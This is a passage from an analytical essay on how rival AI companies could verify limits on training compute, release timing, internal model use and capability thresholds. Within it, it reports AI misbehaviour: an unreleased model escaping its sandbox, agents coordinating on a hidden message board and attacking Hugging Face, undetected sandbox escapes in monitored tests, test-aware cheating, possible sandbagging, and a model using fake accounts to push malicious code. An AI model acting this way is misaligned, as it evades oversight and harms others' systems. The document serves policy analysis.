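Suppose a rival does rather well and knows the active parameters to within a factor of two and the tokens to within a factor of three. If both errors were as bad as possible in the same direction, the estimate would be out by a factor of six. Independent errors seldom line up like that, so it is more reasonable to combine them as random errors on a logarithmic scale:

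√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.3, and e^1.3 ≈ 3.7

An estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP means the true figure is probably between 2.6 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^26. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, the company might have used anywhere from about a quarter of the cap to three and a half times the cap.

Rivals could avoid most false alarms by complaining only when an estimate was more than 3.7 times the cap. If the factors of two and three are 90 per cent ranges and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, rivals would wrongly accuse a company exactly at the cap one time in 20. The middle column of the table shows how often they would catch larger runs. The right-hand column assumes they know the active parameters only to within a factor of four, which is about what Li's method allows after adding the uncertainty about how many parameters are active. The threshold for complaining would then rise to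 5.9 times the cap.

| True size of the run | Caught, if N is known within a factor of 2 | Caught, if N is known within a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the cap | 22% | 16% |
| 4 times the cap | 54% | 36% |
| 10 times the cap | 90% | 69% |

Rivals could probably detect a training run ten times the cap, at least if the company released the model and did not try to disguise it. To detect a run two or three times the cap, they would need to see the training records, so a limit that needs such precision is grade 3, checkable only with access.

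A limit relative to a company's previous model might be easier to check, because some errors affect both estimates equally and cancel out. Nikolić tested the method on pairs of open models, and about nine in ten of its findings that one model was larger were correct. However, the errors cancel only if the company treats both models alike. The apparent shrinking of Claude Opus shows how a change in refusals can distort the comparison.

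A relative limit would also give rivals fewer models to watch. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2028, with a median of 81. Its median forecast for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run at any one time is 14 to 16.

### When a small run produces a strong model

Even a perfect estimate of the released model's compute can mislead, because the company may have done much of the work elsewhere.

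Distillation is probably the most serious problem. A company trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its output to train a smaller "student", which can perform nearly as well and costs much less to run. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. Suppose the teacher takes 10^27 FLOP to train, ten times the cap, and the company never releases it. The student has 100 billion active parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens, so its training takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival that measured the student perfectly would conclude that the company had used only 12% of the cap.

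Questions about obscure facts wouldn't reveal the teacher model, because the student can store only as much as its own parameters allow, so the test would correctly show that the student is small. The student's benchmark scores might seem too high for its size, but a better training method would have the same effect.

Distillation can also lead to false accusations. A small company might train its model on the output of another company's large one and score so well that it appears to have exceeded a cap it never came near. Li's partial remedy is to compare the models' mistakes. Models from different companies almost never invent the same wrong answer about an obscure fact. Models that share the same weights typically give the same wrong answer to 30 to 55 per cent of the questions that both get wrong. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched models from four other developers on 36 to 50 per cent of such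 questions, which suggests that Baidu trained it on a mixture of their output. The comparison could help clear a company whose model learned from a public one, but it doesn't work when the teacher model is secret, because outsiders have no answers to compare.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, with less training compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much on the first stage of training as on the later ones. New ways of teaching models to reason then let them cut first-stage spending roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that once spent $200 million on the first stage and $2 million on the rest could get the same result with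 $20 million and $2 million. A rival that estimated GPT-5's training compute by comparing its scores with those of older models would have overestimated it.

The formula can also underestimate the compute used. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many practice attempts, and the training process may learn from only some of them. The discarded attempts add nothing to D, but generating them still takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If the model with 400 billion active parameters generated 10^14 tokens of practice, this would take 8 × 10^25 FLOP and nearly double the total.

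Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, causes a similar gap. A company can use a lot of compute to produce each token, so the total compute may be much larger than an estimate based on N and D. Epoch AI asks whether the training compute of a small model should include that of a larger model that generated its data. An agreement would have to include it, or companies could easily evade the limit through distillation.

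An agreement would also have to stop companies from splitting one big run into a series of updates that each stay under the limit. Epoch AI's database already adds to a model's total the compute of any earlier model it was built on, and an agreement could copy this rule. Li's comparison of models' wrong answers may help to identify which models are updates. Claude Opus 4.1 shared 89 per cent of its wrong answers with Opus 4, which fits Anthropic's description of it as an update, though this figure comes from only nine questions. Successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 shared less than 10 per cent and look more like separate runs.

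A limit on FLOP allows better algorithms, which may matter more than any breach. Li cites research finding that open models' capability per parameter doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, a model could match one from a year earlier that was about eleven times its size, at least on the reasoning tasks where the trend holds. A company could therefore stay within the cap and still advance quickly. The limit also leaves out experiments. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it used so much for research before the final run.

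### Limiting capability gains instead

Parties that mainly want to slow capability growth could limit it directly. For example, a company might promise that its best model will not score more than an agreed number of points above the industry's best score from six months earlier.

For released models, capability gains would be easier to observe than FLOP. A rival could run the tests itself within days of the release, without guessing at parameters, tokens or profit margins. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) describes a November update with better-justified margins of error and direct comparisons between models. The index is sensitive enough to follow a close race. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February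 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. But the gains have also become smaller, and a limit on small gains would soon be hard to check because of the index's margin of error.

An honest company would find this limit harder to keep than a limit on FLOP, because it can decide in advance how many FLOP to use but finds out how capable a model is only after training it. The parties would need some allowance for accidental breaches, as in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, perhaps with a rule that a company must not release a model that turns out too strong. That rule wouldn't cover how the company uses the model internally.

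A company could also make its public model look weaker than it is, by limiting how long the model reasons before it answers or by training it to do badly on well-known tests. Limiting the reasoning would drive away customers, which gives rivals some protection. Training the model to do badly on known tests would hurt the company less, so the parties would need to keep some of the tests secret and replace them regularly. Scores can also be too high if the test questions have leaked into the training data.

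Antitrust law may be a bigger obstacle. Competitors who agree to limit how quickly they improve their products are restricting quality, and a court would probably find that harder to excuse than a limit on the size of a training run.

The parties could use the index to trigger inspections instead of limiting capability outright. Each company would declare the FLOP used for every new model, including the FLOP used for any teacher model. If a model scored much higher than its declared compute would normally allow, an evaluator would check the training records. The evaluator would report only whether the declaration was accurate, because the high score might come from a better algorithm that the company wanted to keep secret.

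## Release dates and use inside the company before release

A promise not to release a model before an agreed date is grade 1 (openly visible), because a company that wants customers for the model has to announce it and let anyone with an account use it.

A promise to wait for a condition is harder to check. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the pause will last until Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, have improved. Outsiders will see the launch that ends the pause, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the classifiers are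 good enough by then, and Anthropic has not promised a particular standard. The pause also applies only to *general* release, so a preview for selected customers would not break it.

### Previews, partners and quiet updates

Companies have let outsiders use new models without calling it a release. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Five weeks later, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since its launch. In spring 2024, OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o on a public comparison site under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". In both cases, users could tell that the model was new, and many guessed what it was, but such guesses are weak evidence that a company has breached an agreement.

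| Grey case | What outsiders notice | Wording that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Preview for selected customers | Talk among customers, usually within days or weeks | Release starts with the first outside user who is not an evaluator |
| New model inside a partner's product | The product, but perhaps not which model runs it | Use through a partner counts as release |
| Anonymous public trial | A strong model with no known owner | A trial counts, whatever the model's name |
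| New model shipped as an update to an old one | Different answers, if someone is measuring | New weights count if they raise scores by more than an agreed amount |
| Sale of the model's results | The results | Needs a separate rule |

Unannounced updates take the most work to catch. Suppose a rival puts 1,000 test questions to a competitor's model every week, and the model gets about 70 per cent right. If chance affects each week's answers independently, the difference between two weekly scores will have a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a jump of more than four points probably means something has changed. Catching a one-point jump would take about 16,000 questions. Asking the same questions each week should require fewer, because the model will mostly get the same ones wrong.

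However, the change might come from letting an old model reason for longer, which can raise its scores without changing its weights. Li's comparison of wrong answers could help to distinguish this from a new model, since models with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes.

The last case in the table may become more common. Mills (2026), who spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the leading companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. A customer who buys a drug design has not used the model in the ordinary sense, and the company could truthfully say it had released nothing.

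### From first checkpoint to launch

A promise about release doesn't cover the months before it, however carefully the parties define the term. During pretraining, a company regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. An early checkpoint can predict text but isn't very useful as an assistant. After some reinforcement learning, the model can write code, run experiments, grade other models' work and generate training data. It can then help build its successor, even though the company may still be training it. Next, the company tests the model for safety and lets more staff use it, then perhaps offers a preview, and finally launches it.

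OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. More recent gaps are harder to date, but Anthropic has disclosed some. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models over time, including three internal ones from August, September and November. None of the three had been released by the next day, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The August model had therefore gone unreleased for at least three months, though it might be an experiment that Anthropic never meant to sell.

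Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that before releasing its best model, a company could use it to speed up its own research. Outsiders, the group warned, might not notice until the company was far ahead or had lost control of the model.

AI already does a lot of the work in such research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025, according to a summary from Fudan University. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in the same period of 2024. The summary notes that lines of code don't directly measure productivity. The figures also don't separate released models from unreleased ones. A better measure of the overall effect is METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models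 were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### The 14-day wait

To address internal use before release, Anthropic has set a 14-day wait before it uses a model that "advances the frontier" to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei presents the wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

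The cost of waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which the company can go on using. If research goes r times as fast with the new model, a wait of w days costs:

w × (1 − 1/r) days of progress

| Speed with the new model (r) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
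| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

For a single new model, r is probably in the top half of the table now, because METR's "nearly twice as fast" seems to describe the help from all AI, not just the latest model. At that r, a 14-day wait would set Anthropic back a few days. But r should grow as models get better at research, and the temptation to cheat should grow with it.

The wait also limits how fast models can build their own successors. If each new model must wait 14 days before it works on the next, a chain of models can go through at most 26 generations a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for the law, would allow four to six. Neither limit matters much today, because training and testing already take longer than 14 days. They would matter a great deal if a projection by Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*,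 is even roughly right. Hammond extended the trend in release dates and got a new frontier model about every day by January 2027. He doubted that daily releases would make sense, and straight-line forecasts like this often fail, but a fixed wait is still useful because it slows a company most when it is moving fastest.

A company could evade the ceiling by training a series of slightly better models, none of which "advances the frontier" by itself. It could also start using a checkpoint before it declares training finished. To prevent this, an agreement would have to compare each model with the last one that completed the full waiting period, and restart the wait whenever the weights change significantly.

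Rivals can see almost none of this. They don't know which day training ended, so they can't tell when the 14 days began. The model may be running legitimately on the company's research computers, because safety staff are allowed to use it. For example, Anthropic's own models have done much of the work of finding the more than 18,000 security issues it has fixed. If the same model also repairs the software that runs reinforcement learning, somebody has to decide whether that was security work or capability research.

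A breach would most likely come out through a former employee or a technical report that mentioned the model's use in a dated experiment. Either might take months to surface, long after the two-week wait had ended. The promise is grade 3, checkable only with access. An evaluator would need the date training ended and records of which jobs used the model afterwards.

A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be easier to enforce, because a regulator could demand those records and punish false ones. But once the company released the model, competitors could buy access and use it in their own research while its maker was still waiting. Companies have typically held the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index for only about seven weeks, so a developer might no longer have the best model when the wait ended. Amodei's version would probably avoid this problem if it barred every frontier developer from using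 the model in such research, but then each company would have to police its competitors' use of its product.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Constantin reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may well be right, but the delay is even harder for outsiders to confirm than the wait.

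A six-week delay is hard to check partly because it has no public starting point. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the run was due to begin in November, so outsiders can't measure six weeks from then. A company could announce a delay of any length by saying it had planned to start sooner. A promise not to begin pretraining before 15 January would avoid this problem because it sets a fixed date. Someone with access to the training records could check it, which makes it grade 3. A promise to start six weeks later than planned is close to grade 4, because even an evaluator would have to trust the company's old schedule.

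Physical evidence won't help much either. Anthropic's data centres were busy in December with customers, experiments and later stages of training, and a pretraining run would not necessarily have changed how they looked. The run might also be small. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At the 8-bit rate worked out earlier, a tenth of Colossus 2 could do 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. If the next model needs a similar amount of compute, Anthropic could have completed the whole run in about a third of the six weeks, using only a small part of its capacity. There is no sign that it did, but a rival could not confirm that independently.

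The pretraining delay also has no visible effect on Anthropic's products, since customers can use the same Claude models as before (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). It should eventually delay the release of a later model, but by then other things will have affected the date. Journalists can also confuse a delay in pretraining with a delay in release. The summary of Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to the model's *release*. Readers who relied on it might think Anthropic had broken its promise if it launched a model in December that it had finished training in September. That launch would not break the promise about pretraining, though it could break the separate pause on general releases.

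OpenAI's pauses were no easier to check. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI said that it would resume training its most capable models only after adding more safeguards. Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time to catch up, and suspected that publicity played a part. By 22 November, OpenAI had a new internal model. It may have added the safeguards and resumed training in between, so the new model doesn't show that the pause was a sham. The experts could not test their suspicion, and OpenAI could have disproved it only by opening its records.

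Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes Anthropic's call for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on the agreements on intermediate-range missiles. Anthropic said that the leading companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

The table lists Anthropic's steps and the longer wait that Amodei proposes. None of these is a promise to rivals so far, but the table treats each as if it were.

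| Step | What a rival sees | What would reveal a breach | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on general release | Any launch, within hours | The launch itself, though not whether the classifiers were ready | 1 for the launch |
| 14-day wait | Only the announcement | Records of what the model was used for; a leak | 3 |
| Pretraining delay | Only the announcement | Training records, if the promise gives a date | 3, or close to 4 without a date |
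| Later full internal deployment of one model | Only the announcement | Records of who could use it, and a definition of "full" | 3 |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Whatever the regulator publishes | An inspection of the same records | 3 |

### Signs of an unreleased model

Even before a release, rivals can pick up some signs that a company has a much stronger model than the one it sells.

Some of these signs are results that the company chooses to publish. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems, according to Mills. These proofs showed outsiders that the companies had better models than the ones they had released.

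Published proofs are limited as evidence of whether a company is keeping an agreement, though, because the company decides whether and when to publish them. A proof shows that a capable model existed by a certain date, but not how long it had existed, and a company using such a model in breach of an agreement could keep its theorems to itself. A lack of proofs from a secretive competitor is therefore not reassuring. A proof also doesn't show that the model has worked on AI research, though a company with a model that good would have to be quite disciplined to keep its own engineers from using it.

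Training data published by the companies gives a more regular picture. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure called log-perplexity for the company's models since GPT-3.5. It shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and a lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a more recent model about 0.76, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then 47 per cent.

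In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI would have needed almost two years to get from 0.80 to 0.76 at the old rate, but needs about three months at the new one.

The chart places models by release date, so it could exaggerate a change of pace if companies started releasing models sooner after training them. If the gap between training and release shrank from seven months to two over a year, twelve months of progress would reach the public in seven months, and the rate would appear about 1.7 times as high. That is too small to explain a sevenfold increase, so most of the acceleration is probably real. The fit also leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, so the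 result doesn't depend on a model that outsiders cannot try.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. Competitors can learn far more about unreleased models from the curve than they could work out for themselves, including that Anthropic's November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. But the curve dates the internal models only by month, so rivals can't use it to check a promised 14-day wait. A suspicious rival might also mistake the November model for the one whose pretraining Anthropic said it had delayed, which could cause a false alarm.

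Competitors also have to trust the numbers, because OpenAI tests its models on text from its own codebase, which nobody else can use to repeat the measurement. Kaplan also points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could use that second stage of training to make a model much better at research without changing the curve.

Staff are another source of information. Those who spoke to Mills described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and were hard to control in internal tests. With so many people willing to talk, a company would struggle to keep the existence of a remarkable model secret for long. But these people gave only a general impression, without the dates and records that could show whether a company had broken a two-week rule.

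Incidents reveal internal activity that a company did not intend to disclose and may not have known about. Outsiders learned what OpenAI's unreleased models were doing in July 2026 because the models attacked Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz, it emerged only after the attack that OpenAI had spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board. If OpenAI's agents had not attacked other companies' computers, the message board might have stayed unknown for much longer.

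OpenAI apparently failed for months to notice what its own models were doing, which is a worrying precedent for any promise about internal use. A company could declare in good faith that a new model had not been used for capability research while some of its agents were already using the model for that purpose. An evaluator would need records of the model's actual activity to discover this, because the company's list of approved projects would not show it.

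### Whether the race moves indoors

An agreement that limited only releases would therefore cover the public part of the process and leave the rest unrestricted. Companies could keep training, use each model to help build the next, and release a much stronger one on the agreed date. Hammond suspects that by the time new models arrive daily, they will be private by default. Mills reports that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use for safety reasons, though an Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

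The usual reply is that a company that can't sell its best model earns less, buys fewer chips and makes slower progress, even if it uses the model internally.

A rough calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose a company has 100 to spend on research in a quarter. Releasing its new model would add 20 to that budget, and using the model internally would increase the progress it gets from its spending by 25 per cent. If the company does both, it makes 120 × 1.25 = 150 units of progress. If an agreement stops the release but not the internal use, it makes 125, a sixth less. If the company also has to keep the model out of research, it makes 100, a third less. With these invented figures, the release limit alone reduces progress by half as much as the two limits together, but it has no effect if investors make up the missing 20.

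Nolan and The Straits Times both note that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delays. This is only one morning's trading, and the price had already begun to recover from a low the week before. Still, investors did not seem to expect a short delay to leave the company without enough money. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) is less generous in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

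The argument about revenue also gets weaker when several companies hold back together. A company that delays a release alone loses customers to competitors with better models. If all of them delay, they lose only the extra sales that new models would have brought to the whole industry, and they keep earning money from existing models. So an agreement removes much of the financial pressure through which the release limit was supposed to slow them down. It might even free some chips for research, because fewer customers would be using the newest and most demanding models.

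Whatever its effect on revenue, a release limit keeps competitors from training their own models on the output of the unreleased one. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for slowing American companies in general, which would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil from and less to steal. This effect of a release limit slows the followers more than the leader, so it might suit companies that worry about being overtaken, but it would do nothing to stop the leader from pulling away.

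The limit would also make the rest of an agreement harder to check. Rivals estimate the size of a training run from the released model and test its safeguards through an ordinary account. If a company keeps a model internal for an extra six months, rivals get this evidence six months later.

A release date would work better if companies also promised to declare each new frontier model within a few days of finishing training and to say when staff first used it for research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both partly done this by including unreleased models in their published curves. A company could still lie or leave a model out, but it would have committed itself to particular dates, and an employee, an evaluator or a technical paper could later show that they were false.

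## Capability thresholds and test results

A rival that learns of a new model will also want to know whether it is dangerous and what its maker will do if it is. In nine of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared, companies promise to add protections or stop when a model reaches a capability threshold. These thresholds most commonly cover biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research.

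To keep such a promise, the company must run a test, calculate a score, judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and act on that judgment.

| Step | What a rival can see | What it cannot see | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Public tests, and short descriptions of private ones | The private tests, and how hard the company tried | 3 |
| Score | Its own results on a released model | Results on private tests or unreleased versions | 2 for a public test of a released model, otherwise 3 |
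| Judgement | The published conclusion | The deliberation | 3 if the line is a number, close to 4 if it is a phrase |
| Action | A release that the company holds back or limits to some customers | Tighter security, or a halt in training | 1 for the release, 3 for the rest |

### Rerunning a rival's tests

Anyone with an account can run a public test on a released model. If a company announces that its model can't do something and a competitor gets the model to do it, the company was wrong. A failed attempt proves much less, because the competitor may not have tried hard enough.

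Effort makes a big difference. If a model succeeds with probability p in one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a task in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who makes one attempt will probably see no success, but one who makes 20 has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Testers can also give the model better tools, more time to reason or extra training on similar tasks. Seven of the twelve frameworks express an intention to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, but that intention doesn't specify how much effort testers will make. A company that wanted its model to stay below a capability threshold could therefore test it less thoroughly without reporting anything false.

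Scores also depend on which rounds the tester counts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched its actions. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, 45 per cent of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm. AISI left out the rounds in which the model refused to try, 64 per cent of the total. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in only about 16 per cent of all rounds there. A company that had promised to act at 30 per cent could therefore argue either that the model had reached the threshold or that it had not, depending on whether refusals were counted.

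### Why the product on sale misleads

Rivals mostly test models with their makers' safeguards in place. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. A competitor that tests Fable on dangerous biology will mostly measure the safeguards, while a capability threshold concerns what the model could do without them.

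The model can also change under the same name. appsecadventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises a test in which AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the model about a month after its launch, and that this one completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

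Ten attempts are too few for this comparison alone to show much. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that simulation before. A threshold judgement based on the older checkpoint might therefore not hold for the newer one, even though customers would see the same name on both.

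### Checking which model answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical check for this problem in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to a company's interface and to a reference copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and compares the two sets using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

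Here x and x′ are different answers from the interface, y and y′ are different answers from the reference copy, and k measures how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other about as much as answers from the same source, so MMD² should be close to zero. Suppose answers from the same source agree at 60 positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at only 50. Then MMD² is 60 + 60 − 2 × 50 = 20. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the tester can repeatedly split all the answers at random into two groups and count how often the groups differ by at least as much.

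The test used an average of ten answers per prompt. Its median power, or chance of detecting a difference that exists, was 77.4 per cent against a range of alterations, such as compressing a model to save money or training it further. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 of them gave answers that did not match those produced by the weights Meta had published.

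A dishonest provider can make detection much harder by swapping the model only some of the time. If it uses the substitute for one request in ten, MMD² falls to a hundredth of its value, from 20 to 0.2 in the example. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that checks based only on text struggle with such partial swaps and with subtle changes. The probabilities a model assigns to each token give better evidence, but many providers don't offer them.

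A more basic obstacle for rivals is that nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can make a reference copy of their closed models, as anyone could with Meta's published weights. A rival can detect a change by comparing this week's answers with last week's, but this doesn't show whether the company ever tested the version it sells. An outside evaluator could solve this by keeping a set of answers from the version it examined, which rivals could compare with the service's current answers without seeing the weights. The company would have to keep settings such as the hidden instructions the same, or the service would fail the check even if the model hadn't changed.

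### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of the rounds of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

That figure counts how often the possibility of being in a test came up, not how often the model concluded that it was in one or acted differently as a result. It comes from one alignment test of a pre-release version, so it can't be used to estimate how often the released model has such thoughts while working for customers.

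Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Investigators review transcripts of a model's audits, using tools that read its internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested seems connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

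*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) estimates the effect in one small experiment. Peralice, an outsider, gave the public model a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same statement made hardly any difference (57 per cent against 53). Peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the wording that had seemed to have the strongest effect in earlier tests. Still, a rival who ran the test only with that statement would have underestimated the rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

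These results concern how a model behaves. For a capability threshold, the bigger worry is that a model might sandbag, meaning do badly on a test on purpose, and none of these figures shows a model hiding a dangerous ability. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses sandbagging and lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

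Testers with better access can still disagree about what their results mean. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. A rival with an ordinary account has much less evidence than either of them.

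### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested each other's models with permission in early summer 2025. OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published the results in August.

All the models were already public, and OpenAI ran its tests through the public interface. Each company relaxed some "model-external" safeguards for the other, meaning protections outside the model itself, such as filters (OpenAI, 2025). Neither company removed the refusals it had trained into its models. On questions designed to catch invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. So even with a competitor's help, OpenAI could not measure what the models would have done if they had never refused.

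The Claude models were the best at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

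OpenAI warned against reading these results as exact comparisons. In one test, it reused trick prompts that people had found by working with particular models, and the other models might have had different weaknesses. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected its automatic grader's mistakes. Anthropic called the science of such evaluations "new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

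The exercise has two further weaknesses as a model for verification. The companies tested how models tend to behave but did not assess whether any had crossed a capability threshold. They also published late, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5. The exercise did show that competitors can give each other more access than ordinary customers get and publish unflattering results.

The companies called the exchange a pilot. Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models, as Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes. Rivals can use Petri on each other's public models without arranging an exchange, though the safeguards relaxed for the pilot would remain in place.

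### Why the biology thresholds cannot be compared

Even if rivals could see every score, they would have trouble telling which company was closer to its own threshold, because each company words its threshold differently. The table compares thresholds for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos 5.1, published in September, and the others come from METR's collection of December 2025.

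| Company and level | Who gets the help | What they could then do | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | Synthesise a known weapon | The model could "meaningfully help" |
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021 |
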